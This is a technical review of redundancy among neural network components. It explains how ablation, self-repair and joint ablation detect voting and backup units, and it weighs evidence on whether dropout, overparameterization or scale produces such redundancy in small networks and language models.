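# Dropout, overparameterization and scale as sources of redundancy among neural network components

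## Redundant components and how ablation detects them

A trained neural network has redundancy when several of its parts can make the same contribution to the output, so that losing one of them changes the output little. Researchers who want to know why a network gave a particular answer mainly use ablation, which means removing a part and seeing what changes. If another part can do the same job, the removed part looks unimportant even when it was contributing to the answer. Engineers also encounter redundancy when they look for parts they can delete so that a network needs less computation.

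### Units, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output through many simple calculations, using numbers called parameters that it learns from examples. Its smallest component is a unit, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of earlier layers. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image to produce a grid of numbers called a feature map. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) treats a whole feature map as one unit and removes it all at once.

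Most language models use another design, the transformer. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At every token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer changes that list only by adding to it. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads fetch information from earlier positions in the text, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary units that works on one position at a time. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the rule as

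z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads of that layer add, and m(l) is what its MLP adds. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and converts it into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so what counts is the margin between one token's logit and another's.

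Ignoring the rescaling, each logit is a sum of contributions from every part that wrote to the final stream, because the stream is itself a sum. Researchers use the word "component" for any part they can remove separately: a unit, an attention head, a whole layer, or an expert, which is one of several parallel blocks among which some models route each token.

### Removing a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, then running the rest of the network as usual. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the standard replacements. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, so an ablated attention head still writes a constant into the residual stream (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026). Resample ablation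 uses the component's output on another, randomly drawn input.

The choice of replacement value matters because an ablation can do harm both by removing information and by misleading later layers, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To see how much of the damage was spoofing, they searched for the constant that did the least harm to each component of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of picking the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation, so roughly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the misleading value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that zero ablation did more harm than mean ablation. But in the image classifiers of Morcos and colleagues, mean ablation did more harm.

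Experimenters can also remove components one after another and plot performance against the fraction removed, which gives a cumulative ablation curve. The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. Morcos and colleagues average the curves from several random removal orders, because any single order might remove an important unit early.

A transformer component can raise the logit of the right token directly, by writing to the residual stream, or indirectly, by producing output that later components use. Its direct effect is what it adds to the logit with all other components held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when an experimenter ablates it and lets later components respond. McGrath and colleagues found that in a real language model the total effect is often no larger than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because ablation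 also deprives later components of input.

### Voting

Suppose a model must predict one of two names. Without five particular components, the correct name would be 1.5 logits behind the other. Each of the five adds 1 logit to the correct name, so with all five it is ahead by 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 logits. The probabilities below assume that these two names are the only options.

| Components removed | Margin | Probability of the right name | Answer |
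|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 97% | right |
| 1 | 2.5 | 92% | right |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% | right |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62% | right |
| 4 | −0.5 | 38% | wrong |
| 5 | −1.5 | 18% | wrong |

An experimenter who removes the components one at a time and checks only the answer will correctly measure no change, and will conclude that none of them matters. Reading the logits, which is an equally correct measurement, will show that each component contributes exactly 1.

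Similar redundancy occurs among attention heads in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. When a picture contradicts what the model learned in training, a group of 21 heads pushes towards the learned answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that in 85.5% of the examples where removing the whole group changed the answer, no single head's removal did, though single removals still cut the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. In a smaller model, PaliGemma 3B, the same figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so the degree of redundancy varies between models. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, call a similar pattern among single neurons "redundant voting".

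Ablating a component that contributes to the output doesn't always change the logits noticeably. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two neurons that feed a third whose response levels off. Either one alone drives the third neuron almost to its ceiling, and the two together drive it barely higher, so removing one changes very little, even on a continuous measure. Mueller thought that effects in neural networks usually add together, and knew of no confirmed example of this levelling off in a large language model.

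### Backup

Suppose an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The later parts of the network changed their output and made up 0.3 of the missing 0.5.

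Self-repair is weaker evidence of redundancy than it first looks, because the natural explanation, a backup component that contributes more once another is removed, is not the only one. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Self-repair can also occur when a later component partly cancels an earlier one. If the earlier component adds x to a logit and the later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the earlier one also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, even though no component has taken over the earlier one's function.

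### Why a harmless ablation proves little

In 2019, Michel and colleagues tested the 144 attention heads of BERT, another early language model, one at a time. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that most of them mattered little. There could be at least three reasons for this, and a story from the philosophy of causation, retold by Mueller, distinguishes two of them. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks arrive together and either would have broken the bottle, this is voting. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle had hers missed, this is backup. The third reason is spare capacity, meaning components that do nothing useful and can therefore be removed without harm.

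The literature often treats spare capacity and redundancy as the same thing, although they are different. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) uses redundancy as a stand-in for excess capacity, on the evidence that speech-recognition models of 7 to 8 billion parameters still work well with about 60% of their decoder layers. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) removed half of the language blocks from four robot-control models, and all four matched or beat their original scores. One model's average score rose from 95.0 to 98.3. The proposed explanation, that short robot instructions need far less language ability than these models inherit, is plausible. However, both experiments trained the models further after the removal, so the remaining layers could have learned to do what the removed layers did. The results therefore don't show that the removed layers were unused in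 the original models.

Could a sufficiently careful study of single components sort this out? Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that in general it could not. Their proof builds a small model with a primary component, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. The push towards the right answer has the strength

q + (1 − q) · b

where q is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is gone, and b is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it is gone. The irrelevant component appears nowhere in the formula. While the primary is present, q is 1 and the backup's term is multiplied by zero. Removing the backup then changes nothing, and neither does removing n. Their gradients (how much the output would shift if their activations moved slightly) are zero too. With the primary gone, q is 0 and the backup supplies the entire push, while n still supplies none. So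 the two differ completely, and no test that looks at one component at a time in the intact model can detect it.

### Joint ablation

The remedy is to remove components together and compare the joint damage with the sum of the damages from removing each one alone. The following cases show the expected damage, in logits, for a pair A and B.

| Relation between A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Joint minus sum |
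|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters worth 1 each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A worth 0.5, B a dormant backup worth 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mutual backups, worth 0.5 each, each able to add 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Spare capacity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B both needed for one push of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When two components back each other up, removing either one does little damage because the other compensates. Removing both does more damage (1.0) than the two single removals added together (0.4). Components that vote without backing each other up show this excess in the answer but not in the logit, so it helps to record both.

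In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten four-layer transformers to sort numbers. Removing certain early components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye calls this a 14-fold excess, but that figure is the joint loss divided by the average single loss, not by the sum of the single losses. Ye counts 35 attention heads of this kind across the ten networks, or three to four each. On that count, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss is nearer four times the sum, which is still a large excess. The excess did not appear in every network. In one, the single losses averaged 9.0 points and the joint loss was 14.0, which is less than two average single losses added together.

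If one head compensates when another is removed, each single ablation does less damage, which raises the joint damage relative to the sum of the single damages. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a transformer that classifies particle jets, also appeals to compensation but treats joint damage below the sum as the mark of redundancy. Such a shortfall fits better with two heads that depend on each other, or with one head so important that removing it leaves little performance to lose. The heads in that study may well be similar, but the shortfall isn't good evidence that they are interchangeable.

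Ablating components in pairs can also miss redundancy. If three components can each do a job alone, removing any two of them has no effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of ablating a set equals the sum of the single effects plus a separate interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group inside it. BERT's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so testing every group soon becomes impractical as group size grows.

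Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare backups to an OR gate, a circuit that switches on if either of its inputs is on. Switching off one input has no effect while the other is on, but starting with both off and switching on one at a time reveals the effect of each. In a language model, this means running a corrupted prompt and restoring single components from a clean run. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that restoring components finds complete OR gates but not complete AND gates, and that removing them does the reverse, so they combine the two. Gong and colleagues instead remove the primary component first and then retest every other component. This takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, but the primary component must already be known. Voters have no primary component,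 and Mueller notes that it is unclear where a search should begin.

### Three proposed sources

One hypothesis is that redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that silences a random fraction of units at each step. A network that keeps some piece of information in a single unit will fail whenever that unit is silent, so training should favour copies. Morcos and colleagues add that it should favour only as many copies as the network needs to survive the dropout fraction. If so, a network trained with 30% dropout should have a cumulative ablation curve that stays flat up to about 30%, with no protection from dropout beyond that. If dropout is the main source of redundancy, networks trained without it should have few backups.

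Another hypothesis is overparameterization, which means having more parameters than the network needs to fit its training data. The extra parameters could hold copies of other components, or they could be idle spare capacity. Both versions predict that widening a network on a fixed task makes a larger fraction of it removable, so joint ablation is needed to distinguish them. Depth may matter as well as width. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the residual stream of a transformer holds a draft answer, which each layer refines. Several heads at different depths could then perform the same task, with the earliest normally doing it and a later one doing it only if it were still undone. On this view, backups don't require dropout and should be most common where neighbouring layers do similar work.

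The remaining hypothesis is that redundancy comes from scale, so larger models trained on more text have more of it. This hypothesis and overparameterization predict different results when the training text grows along with the model. If excess parameters are the cause, redundancy should depend on tokens per parameter (the amount of training text divided by model size), and a large model with plenty of text should have no more of it than a small one, whereas if size itself is the cause, redundancy should still grow. Differences in the number of components complicate the test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, so an average head in the larger model supplies a smaller share of the output, and removing it would do less damage even if no head could replace another. A fair comparison has to remove the same fraction of each model and check whether the joint damage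 exceeds the sum of the damage from removing each component alone.

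## Small networks trained with dropout

Dropout is the easiest of the proposed sources of redundancy to test, because an experimenter can turn it on or off without changing anything else about the network. For very simple networks, theorists can also derive its effect mathematically. Dropout spreads computation over more units, but this doesn't always produce units that can replace each other.

### The procedure and its original rationale

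Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), and Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described it more fully in *Dropout* (2014). For each new training example, dropout independently and randomly keeps each unit or sets its output to zero. The remaining, thinned network produces an answer, and training adjusts only the weights (the multipliers in each unit's weighted sum) that took part. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, which all share the same weights, and most of them are never sampled during training.

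After training, every unit stays on. If training turned off half of the units at a time, the next layer would now receive about twice its usual input, so the procedure halves the units' outgoing weights. An equivalent version doubles the output of the units left on during training and doesn't change the weights afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to turn off 50% of the hidden units (those between input and output) and 20% of the inputs.

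Dropout was meant to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training data and does badly on new data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, a network trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights misclassified 1.62% of the test images. Adding dropout reduced the error rate to 1.25%.

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the improvement to a reduction in what they call co-adaptation. In ordinary training, each weight changes to reduce the error given what all the other units are currently doing, so a unit can end up correcting the mistakes of a few specific units. These corrections can fit the training data very well and still fail on new data. Under 50% dropout, each of those other units is missing half of the time, so training favours units that are useful alongside many different combinations of other units.

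"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" compares dropout to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people. If each person independently plays their part with probability 0.9, the plot of fifty succeeds about 0.5% of the time. A plot of five succeeds 59% of the time, and at least one of the ten almost always does. By this analogy, robustness comes from several small groups that can each do something useful alone, which is close to the definition of redundancy.

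In the 2014 paper, the direct evidence that dropout makes hidden units rely less on particular other units is mostly visual. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks, each with 256 hidden units, to reproduce MNIST images, one with dropout and one without, and plotted what each hidden unit detects. The networks reproduced the images about equally well. With dropout, individual units detected edges, strokes and spots, while without it they didn't seem to detect anything meaningful. The plots fit the claim, but they are weak evidence about redundancy, because a unit that detects a recognizable stroke may still be the only one that detects it.

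### Why dropout makes units equally strong

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, derive the effect exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer, where units output their weighted sums without applying a nonlinear function. The simplest case has one input x, one output and r hidden units. Unit i multiplies the input by its incoming weight vᵢ, and the output layer multiplies the result by uᵢ, so the unit contributes aᵢ = uᵢvᵢ to the network's overall weight. The task is to output Mx, where M is a fixed number and x² averages 1.

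Without dropout, the expected squared error is (M − Σaᵢ)², so only the sum of the contributions aᵢ matters. If M is 2 and there are two units, contributions of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 all fit perfectly.

Now suppose that dropout keeps each unit with probability θ and scales up the survivors by 1/θ. Unit i then contributes aᵢ/θ with probability θ and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is still aᵢ, but it now has a variance of aᵢ²(1 − θ)/θ. The expected squared error equals the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output, and the variances add up because the random choices are independent. Training with dropout therefore minimizes

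(M − Σaᵢ)² + λ Σaᵢ², where λ = (1 − θ)/θ

With several inputs and outputs, the penalty for each unit becomes λ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖², where uᵢ is the unit's outgoing weight vector and vᵢ is its incoming one.

With 50% dropout, λ = 1. Among the earlier perfect fits, the penalty is then 4 for contributions of 2 and 0, 2 for 1 and 1, and 34 for 5 and −3. For any fixed sum, the sum of squares is smallest when all the contributions are equal, so the best solution makes every unit contribute equally.

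The objective is also lowest when the units' total contribution falls somewhat short of the target. For a single unit, the objective is (2 − a)² + a², which has a minimum of 2 at a = 1. For two equal units, it is (2 − 2a)² + 2a², which has a minimum of 4/3 at a = 2/3. In general, each of r units contributes M/(r + λ) at the minimum, where the objective is λM²/(r + λ). With M = 2 and 50% dropout, this gives the following values.

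| Hidden units | Contribution of each | Overall weight | Objective | Overall weight after removing one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

Mianjy and colleagues trained the two-unit case with M = 2, in a version where each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are the same number. Training ended with equal units from two starting points and at three strengths of dropout. They also trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units. The differences in strength between units shrank towards zero, and shrank faster with more dropout.

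When one unit in this model is removed, the others contribute exactly what they did before and do not compensate for the loss. Removing a single unit is harmless only because the model has many units and each contributes a small share.

Units of equal strength aren't necessarily redundant. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and each output should be twice the matching input. Under 50% dropout, one of the best possible solutions has the first unit carry the first input and the second unit carry the second, each with a weight of 1. The units are equal, but removing either one loses an input completely. With four hidden units, there is room for two per input. So on this analysis, dropout produces redundancy only if the network has more units than separate things to represent, and the dropout hypothesis partly depends on the overparameterization hypothesis.

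### Copies or codes

Srivastava and colleagues expected the hidden units in a layer to stay different from each other, even when there are units to spare. They called making many copies of each unit a "poor solution", for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. A layer can be redundant without containing copies. Suppose it has to hold two numbers, A and B, and survive the loss of any one unit. Copying takes four units, holding A, A, B and B, but three units holding A, B and A + B are enough, because any two of those values determine the third.

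A drawback of the three-unit scheme is that later layers must detect which unit is missing. Losing a unit can mix some of B into a plain weighted sum for A, whereas losing a copy in the copying scheme only shrinks the sum.

Researchers studied networks with unreliable hidden units before dropout existed. In 1992, Judd and Munro's *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* followed up Séquin and Clay's 1990 claim that training a network with faults makes it more robust. Their first networks had eight inputs, 30 hidden units and eight outputs, and had to switch on the output that matched the active input. During training, hidden units misfired at random with a probability of 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. Misfiring reversed the sign of a unit's output, which is a harsher fault than an output of zero. Networks trained with more misfiring did better when units misfired in testing.

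Judd and Munro also measured how far apart the patterns of hidden activity for different inputs were. The distances grew with the rate of misfiring. Error-correcting codes separate messages in a similar way, making them differ in many places so that a few errors can't turn one into another. A smaller network with six unreliable hidden units learned to store three copies of one binary digit in each half of the layer, giving the patterns 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. This arrangement suited the faults in the experiment, since at most one unit in each half could misfire at a time. The network also needed an extra layer of two reliable units to read the code.

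The best evidence that dropout itself leads to copies is in Zhang and Xu's *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022). They extend the penalty to nonlinear networks with dropout on the last hidden layer, where it becomes proportional to each unit's squared contribution to the output, averaged over the training examples. To test whether this penalty explains dropout's effect, they trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images, using either dropout or the penalty alone. Both methods reached over 88% test accuracy, compared with 79% when neither was used.

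Zhang and Xu then trained networks of the same width to fit a set of points, starting from weights that ordinary training barely changes. With dropout, the incoming weights of the hidden units lined up along a few shared directions. The units were ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so two units with the same direction respond to the same inputs and differ only in strength. The wide network was therefore equivalent to a much narrower one, because it contained several scaled copies of each of the narrower network's units.

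*An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) conjectures instead that the best arrangement spreads the units' weight directions as evenly as possible (an equiangular tight frame, or ETF), which generalizes the trick of storing A, B and A + B. In a test with 150 units encoding 75 numbers, training with dropout reduced both the reconstruction error and the largest overlap between any two units, though the overlap stayed above the theoretical minimum. This result probably differs from Zhang and Xu's because the decoder in the ETF experiment adjusts its calculation to whichever units have not been dropped, whereas the output layer in Zhang and Xu's networks is a fixed weighted sum, which favours copies. Most layers of ordinary networks also apply fixed weights, but later layers in a deep network could do some of the adjusting.

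Redundancy of any form seems to leave a network less room for distinct features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes small networks with 16 to 128 hidden units that had to judge whether the number of active inputs in each of three groups was odd or even. As dropout rose from 0 to 90%, the estimated number of distinct features in the hidden layer fell by up to half, with smaller drops in wider networks. The suggested explanation is that each feature takes up several units under dropout, which leaves space for fewer features. However, the noise that dropout adds to training could also lower the estimate by making some features too hard to learn.

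*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) measures redundancy more directly, as information that several units each carry on their own. In small networks trained on two logic tasks, dropout significantly increased this redundancy in the hidden layers. Together with Zhang and Xu's result, this is fairly good evidence that dropout causes redundancy in small networks, rather than only evening out the strength of the units.

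### The ablation test on handwritten digits

To test dropout, Morcos and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, silencing 10%, 20% or 30% of the units during training. Some networks learned from the true labels and others from randomly shuffled labels, which no general rule can predict, so the second group could only memorize the answer for each image. They then plotted cumulative ablation curves, which show how accuracy on the training images changes as more units are removed.

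Networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels both lost very little accuracy until the fraction of units removed exceeded the fraction that dropout had silenced in training. Past that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy quickly, while those trained on true labels kept much more of theirs. For the networks trained on true labels, the accuracy curves were similar across the three dropout fractions.

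Morcos and colleagues interpreted the random-label result as a sign that these networks had made only the minimum number of copies needed to withstand dropout. If k units hold the same item and an experimenter removes a fraction f of all units at random, the chance of losing every copy is roughly fᵏ. Suppose the network can tolerate losing 1% of its items during training.

| Dropout in training | Copies needed | Items lost with 10% of units removed | With 30% removed | With 50% removed |
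|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1% | 9% | 25% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 4 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 6% |

In this model, protection declines gradually, with no sudden drop at the dropout fraction used in training. The decline is much steeper if recalling one image's label takes ten separate items. With four copies of each item, the chance of losing every copy of at least one item is about 8% when 30% of the units are removed and 48% when half are removed. This roughly matches curves that start to drop soon after the training dropout fraction.

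The copying account is plausible for the networks that memorized, but Morcos and colleagues didn't check whether any units were in fact copies. Overlapping codes, or many units that each contribute a little, could produce similar curves. The networks with random labels also took longer to train and ended with a worse fit at higher dropout, so their curves start from networks that didn't fit the training data equally well.

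The result for true labels fits the dropout hypothesis less well. If dropout were the main source of robustness, a network trained with 30% dropout should tolerate many more removals than one trained with 10%, and it didn't. Something else must have protected these networks once the fraction of units removed exceeded the fraction dropped during training. Morcos and colleagues suspect that a network needs less of its capacity to learn a real pattern than to memorize, in which case the robustness would come from spare capacity more than redundancy. The comparison included no networks trained without dropout, so we can't tell from it how much protection 10% dropout added.

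### An objection to the co-adaptation argument

The original argument held that dropout stops units from depending on particular partners. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, prove that it can do the opposite. Their data consist of two examples, one with all the inputs on and a target output of 1, and one with all the inputs off and a target output of 0. The obvious solution is to add up the inputs using positive weights, but dropout here drops half of the inputs as well as half of the hidden units. With 20 inputs, typically 8 to 12 survive, and the network's output varies with that number.

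Negative weights can remove the fluctuation. Helmbold and Long build a block with one hidden unit per input. Each unit switches on when its own input is present and all earlier inputs are missing, so exactly one unit in the block switches on unless all the inputs are dropped. The network contains many such blocks so that the effect of dropout among the hidden units averages out.

With more than 18 inputs and wide enough hidden layers, every network that minimizes the dropout objective provably has at least one negative weight. The same holds for two inputs, where the objective can approach 1/10 with negative weights but can't get below 1/8 without them.

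Helmbold and Long say that this use of negative weights is "arguably" co-adaptation. That seems fair for their block, because the second unit is useful only because the first covers all the cases in which input 1 is present. The theorem, however, concerns the best possible network on a very artificial task and guarantees only a single negative weight, so it is compatible with dropout reducing co-adaptation in most practical networks. It does rule out the claim that dropout always makes units independent of each other.

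The block also contains a kind of backup. When every input is present, only the first unit in each block is active. Removing input 1 activates the second unit, and the block's total stays the same. Removing the first hidden unit doesn't activate the second, because input 1 still suppresses it. In a deeper network, the inputs to such a block could be units in an earlier layer, and ablating one of those would activate a unit downstream. So dropout could in principle produce backup components as well as voters. Helmbold and Long regard this mainly as a drawback, since a wide layer that has to cancel the noise from dropout has less capacity left for the patterns in the data.

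## Language models pretrained with and without dropout

Dropout makes small networks more redundant, but it can explain redundancy in large language models only if their developers use it, and by 2023 most didn't. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Dropout is still relevant because a few experiments compare language models with and without it, and because a shortage of new text gives developers a reason to use it again.

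### From half of the units to none

In 2012, Hinton and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 for hidden units. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, describe how rates fell after that. The original transformer of 2017 used 0.3, and BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, while the developers of LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, reported no dropout. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, list GPT-3, PaLM, Chinchilla and Gopher as other large models trained without it. The one exception they give is Galactica, which has 120 billion parameters. Its developers also trained on their text four times, which was unusual and probably connected to their use of dropout.

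Dropout was meant to prevent overfitting, which depends on a model seeing the same data repeatedly. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, most developers of that period showed the model each passage only once or a few times. When every passage is new, memorizing the quirks of one doesn't improve predictions on the next, so there is little overfitting to prevent. Dropout still hinders training, because each step uses a network with some of its components disabled.

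Xue and colleagues tested dropout with and without repeated training data on T5, a model that learns to fill in missing words. Dropout lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 63.6% when the model saw about 34 billion tokens once each, but raised it from 61.7% to 62.9% when the model saw about 134 million tokens 256 times each.

### A controlled comparison

Liu and colleagues ran a broader test of dropout in single-pass training. They pretrained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also pretrained Pythia, a next-token predictor, on the Pile, a public text collection, using versions with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They call the BERT model BERT-base in the main text but BERT-Large in an appendix. They applied dropout to both the attention and MLP parts of each layer, comparing rates of 0 and 0.1 for BERT and 0 and 0.3 for Pythia.

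Pythia also had an "early dropout" version, which used dropout only for the first 35% of training. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) had recommended this schedule for networks that fail to learn even their training data well.

| Test | Models | Task | Result without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | BERT, Pythia | Predict text withheld from training | Better |
| BLiMP | Pythia | Give the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability, across 67 grammatical phenomena | Better |
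| SQuAD | BERT | Find the answer to a question in a passage | Better |
| MNLI | BERT | Judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Marginally better |

BERT needed fine-tuning before the last two tests. Liu and colleagues used dropout in that stage for every model, so the differences come from pretraining. Early dropout also did worse than no dropout. The harm grew with the dropout rate, since the larger Pythia's loss was further from that of the dropout-free model at a rate of 0.3 than at 0.15.

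These models are small by current standards, and the larger Pythia trained on only four sequences per step, so its updates were very noisy even without dropout. The dropout penalty may therefore differ in size in an ordinary large run, but it would probably still exist, since Xue and colleagues also found one with a different model and different text.

### Are facts harder to edit after dropout?

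Liu and colleagues then asked whether dropout changes how a model stores facts. They took facts that BERT could complete in several phrasings, such as a country's capital, and shuffled the answers within each type of fact. They tried to edit the model to give the new answers, including in phrasings that the editing procedure had not used.

Liu and colleagues compared two editing methods, MEND and ReFT. MEND starts from the weight change that ordinary training on the new fact would produce. It uses a trained auxiliary network to turn this into a more targeted change that installs the new answer and leaves unrelated facts alone. ReFT learns a small correction to the model's internal activations and leaves the weights unchanged. They applied this correction in four layers, at the first and last tokens of the input.

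After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on the BERT models without dropout. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but small, and Liu and colleagues call these models only "slightly more editable". ReFT showed no significant difference.

Their explanation is that dropout leads a model to store "multiple independent copies of facts", so an edit has to reach more places. This would be the kind of redundancy this report covers, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody counted copies in these models. The models without dropout were also better at predicting text, and a better model might be easier to edit for reasons unrelated to copies. The ReFT result is weak evidence for or against this hypothesis, because correcting the activations could override several copies at once.

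Jointly ablating the components that supply a fact in each model would be a more direct test. Liu and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could run this test.

### Why repeated text could bring dropout back

Computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of human writing, so developers increasingly train on the same text more than once. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how the value of a token changes with repetition, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 epochs (passes over the data). A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

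They also found a formula for how much higher the loss is than it would have been with the same amount of entirely new text:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) · N / U

Here R is the number of epochs, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. Loss is in bits per byte of text. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters trains for four epochs. With 2 billion unique tokens, z is 0.15 and the extra loss is about 0.003. With 200 million unique tokens, z is 1.5 and the extra loss is about 0.031, nearly twelve times as much.

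So repetition does the most harm when there is little unique text per parameter, which is also the condition that makes a model overparameterized. Developers therefore have the most reason to use dropout in their most overparameterized models. If such a model turns out to be highly redundant, only comparison with a matched model trained without dropout could show whether dropout or overparameterization was responsible.

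Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested dropout on heavily repeated data by training a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Without dropout, the loss on held-out text began to rise after about 10,000 steps. MLP dropout of 0.1 or 0.3 gave much lower loss and better scores on other tasks, but 0.5 was too high. Attention dropout of 0.1 also stopped the loss from rising but barely improved the task scores.

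MLP dropout at a rate of 0.1 raised the average score on six tasks from 46.8 to 51.3. Almost half of that gain came from one task, Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

MLP dropout switches off individual units, as the original method did. Attention dropout blocks some of the connections through which a head reads earlier tokens but leaves the head itself working. It therefore does little to directly encourage backups for whole heads, although a head might learn to collect the same information from several tokens.

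Dropout can be turned on partway through training. Xue and colleagues left it off for the first 33,000 of 524,000 steps, and the model learned faster early on and ended with about the same accuracy as with dropout throughout. For their largest model, with roughly 3 billion parameters, a rate of 0.1 didn't fully prevent the decline from repetition, and rates of 0.2 and 0.3 worked best.

Dropout can have side effects when the repeated text is narrow. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained finished models further on small specialist datasets. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, dropout on the hidden activations raised the average coding score from 29.0 to 30.7, but the score on a test of following instructions fell from 42.4 to 13.5. The damage was much milder when the specialist text was mathematics, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model lost no general ability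 on average.

### Weight decay and masked inputs

Other regularization methods can be used in place of dropout, and they don't all have the same implications for redundancy. One is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million unique tokens and found that the best weight decay values were 4 to 32 times the usual 0.1. In a model with 257 million parameters, retuning the training with strong weight decay cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42.

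Xu and colleagues then added input masking, which hides random tokens in the model's input text. At each step, the model trained on each passage twice, once intact and once with up to half of its tokens masked, and had to predict the original next token both times. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. All of these models also used dropout of 0.1, so the experiment shows that masking helps models that already use dropout and weight decay, but not how much the dropout contributed.

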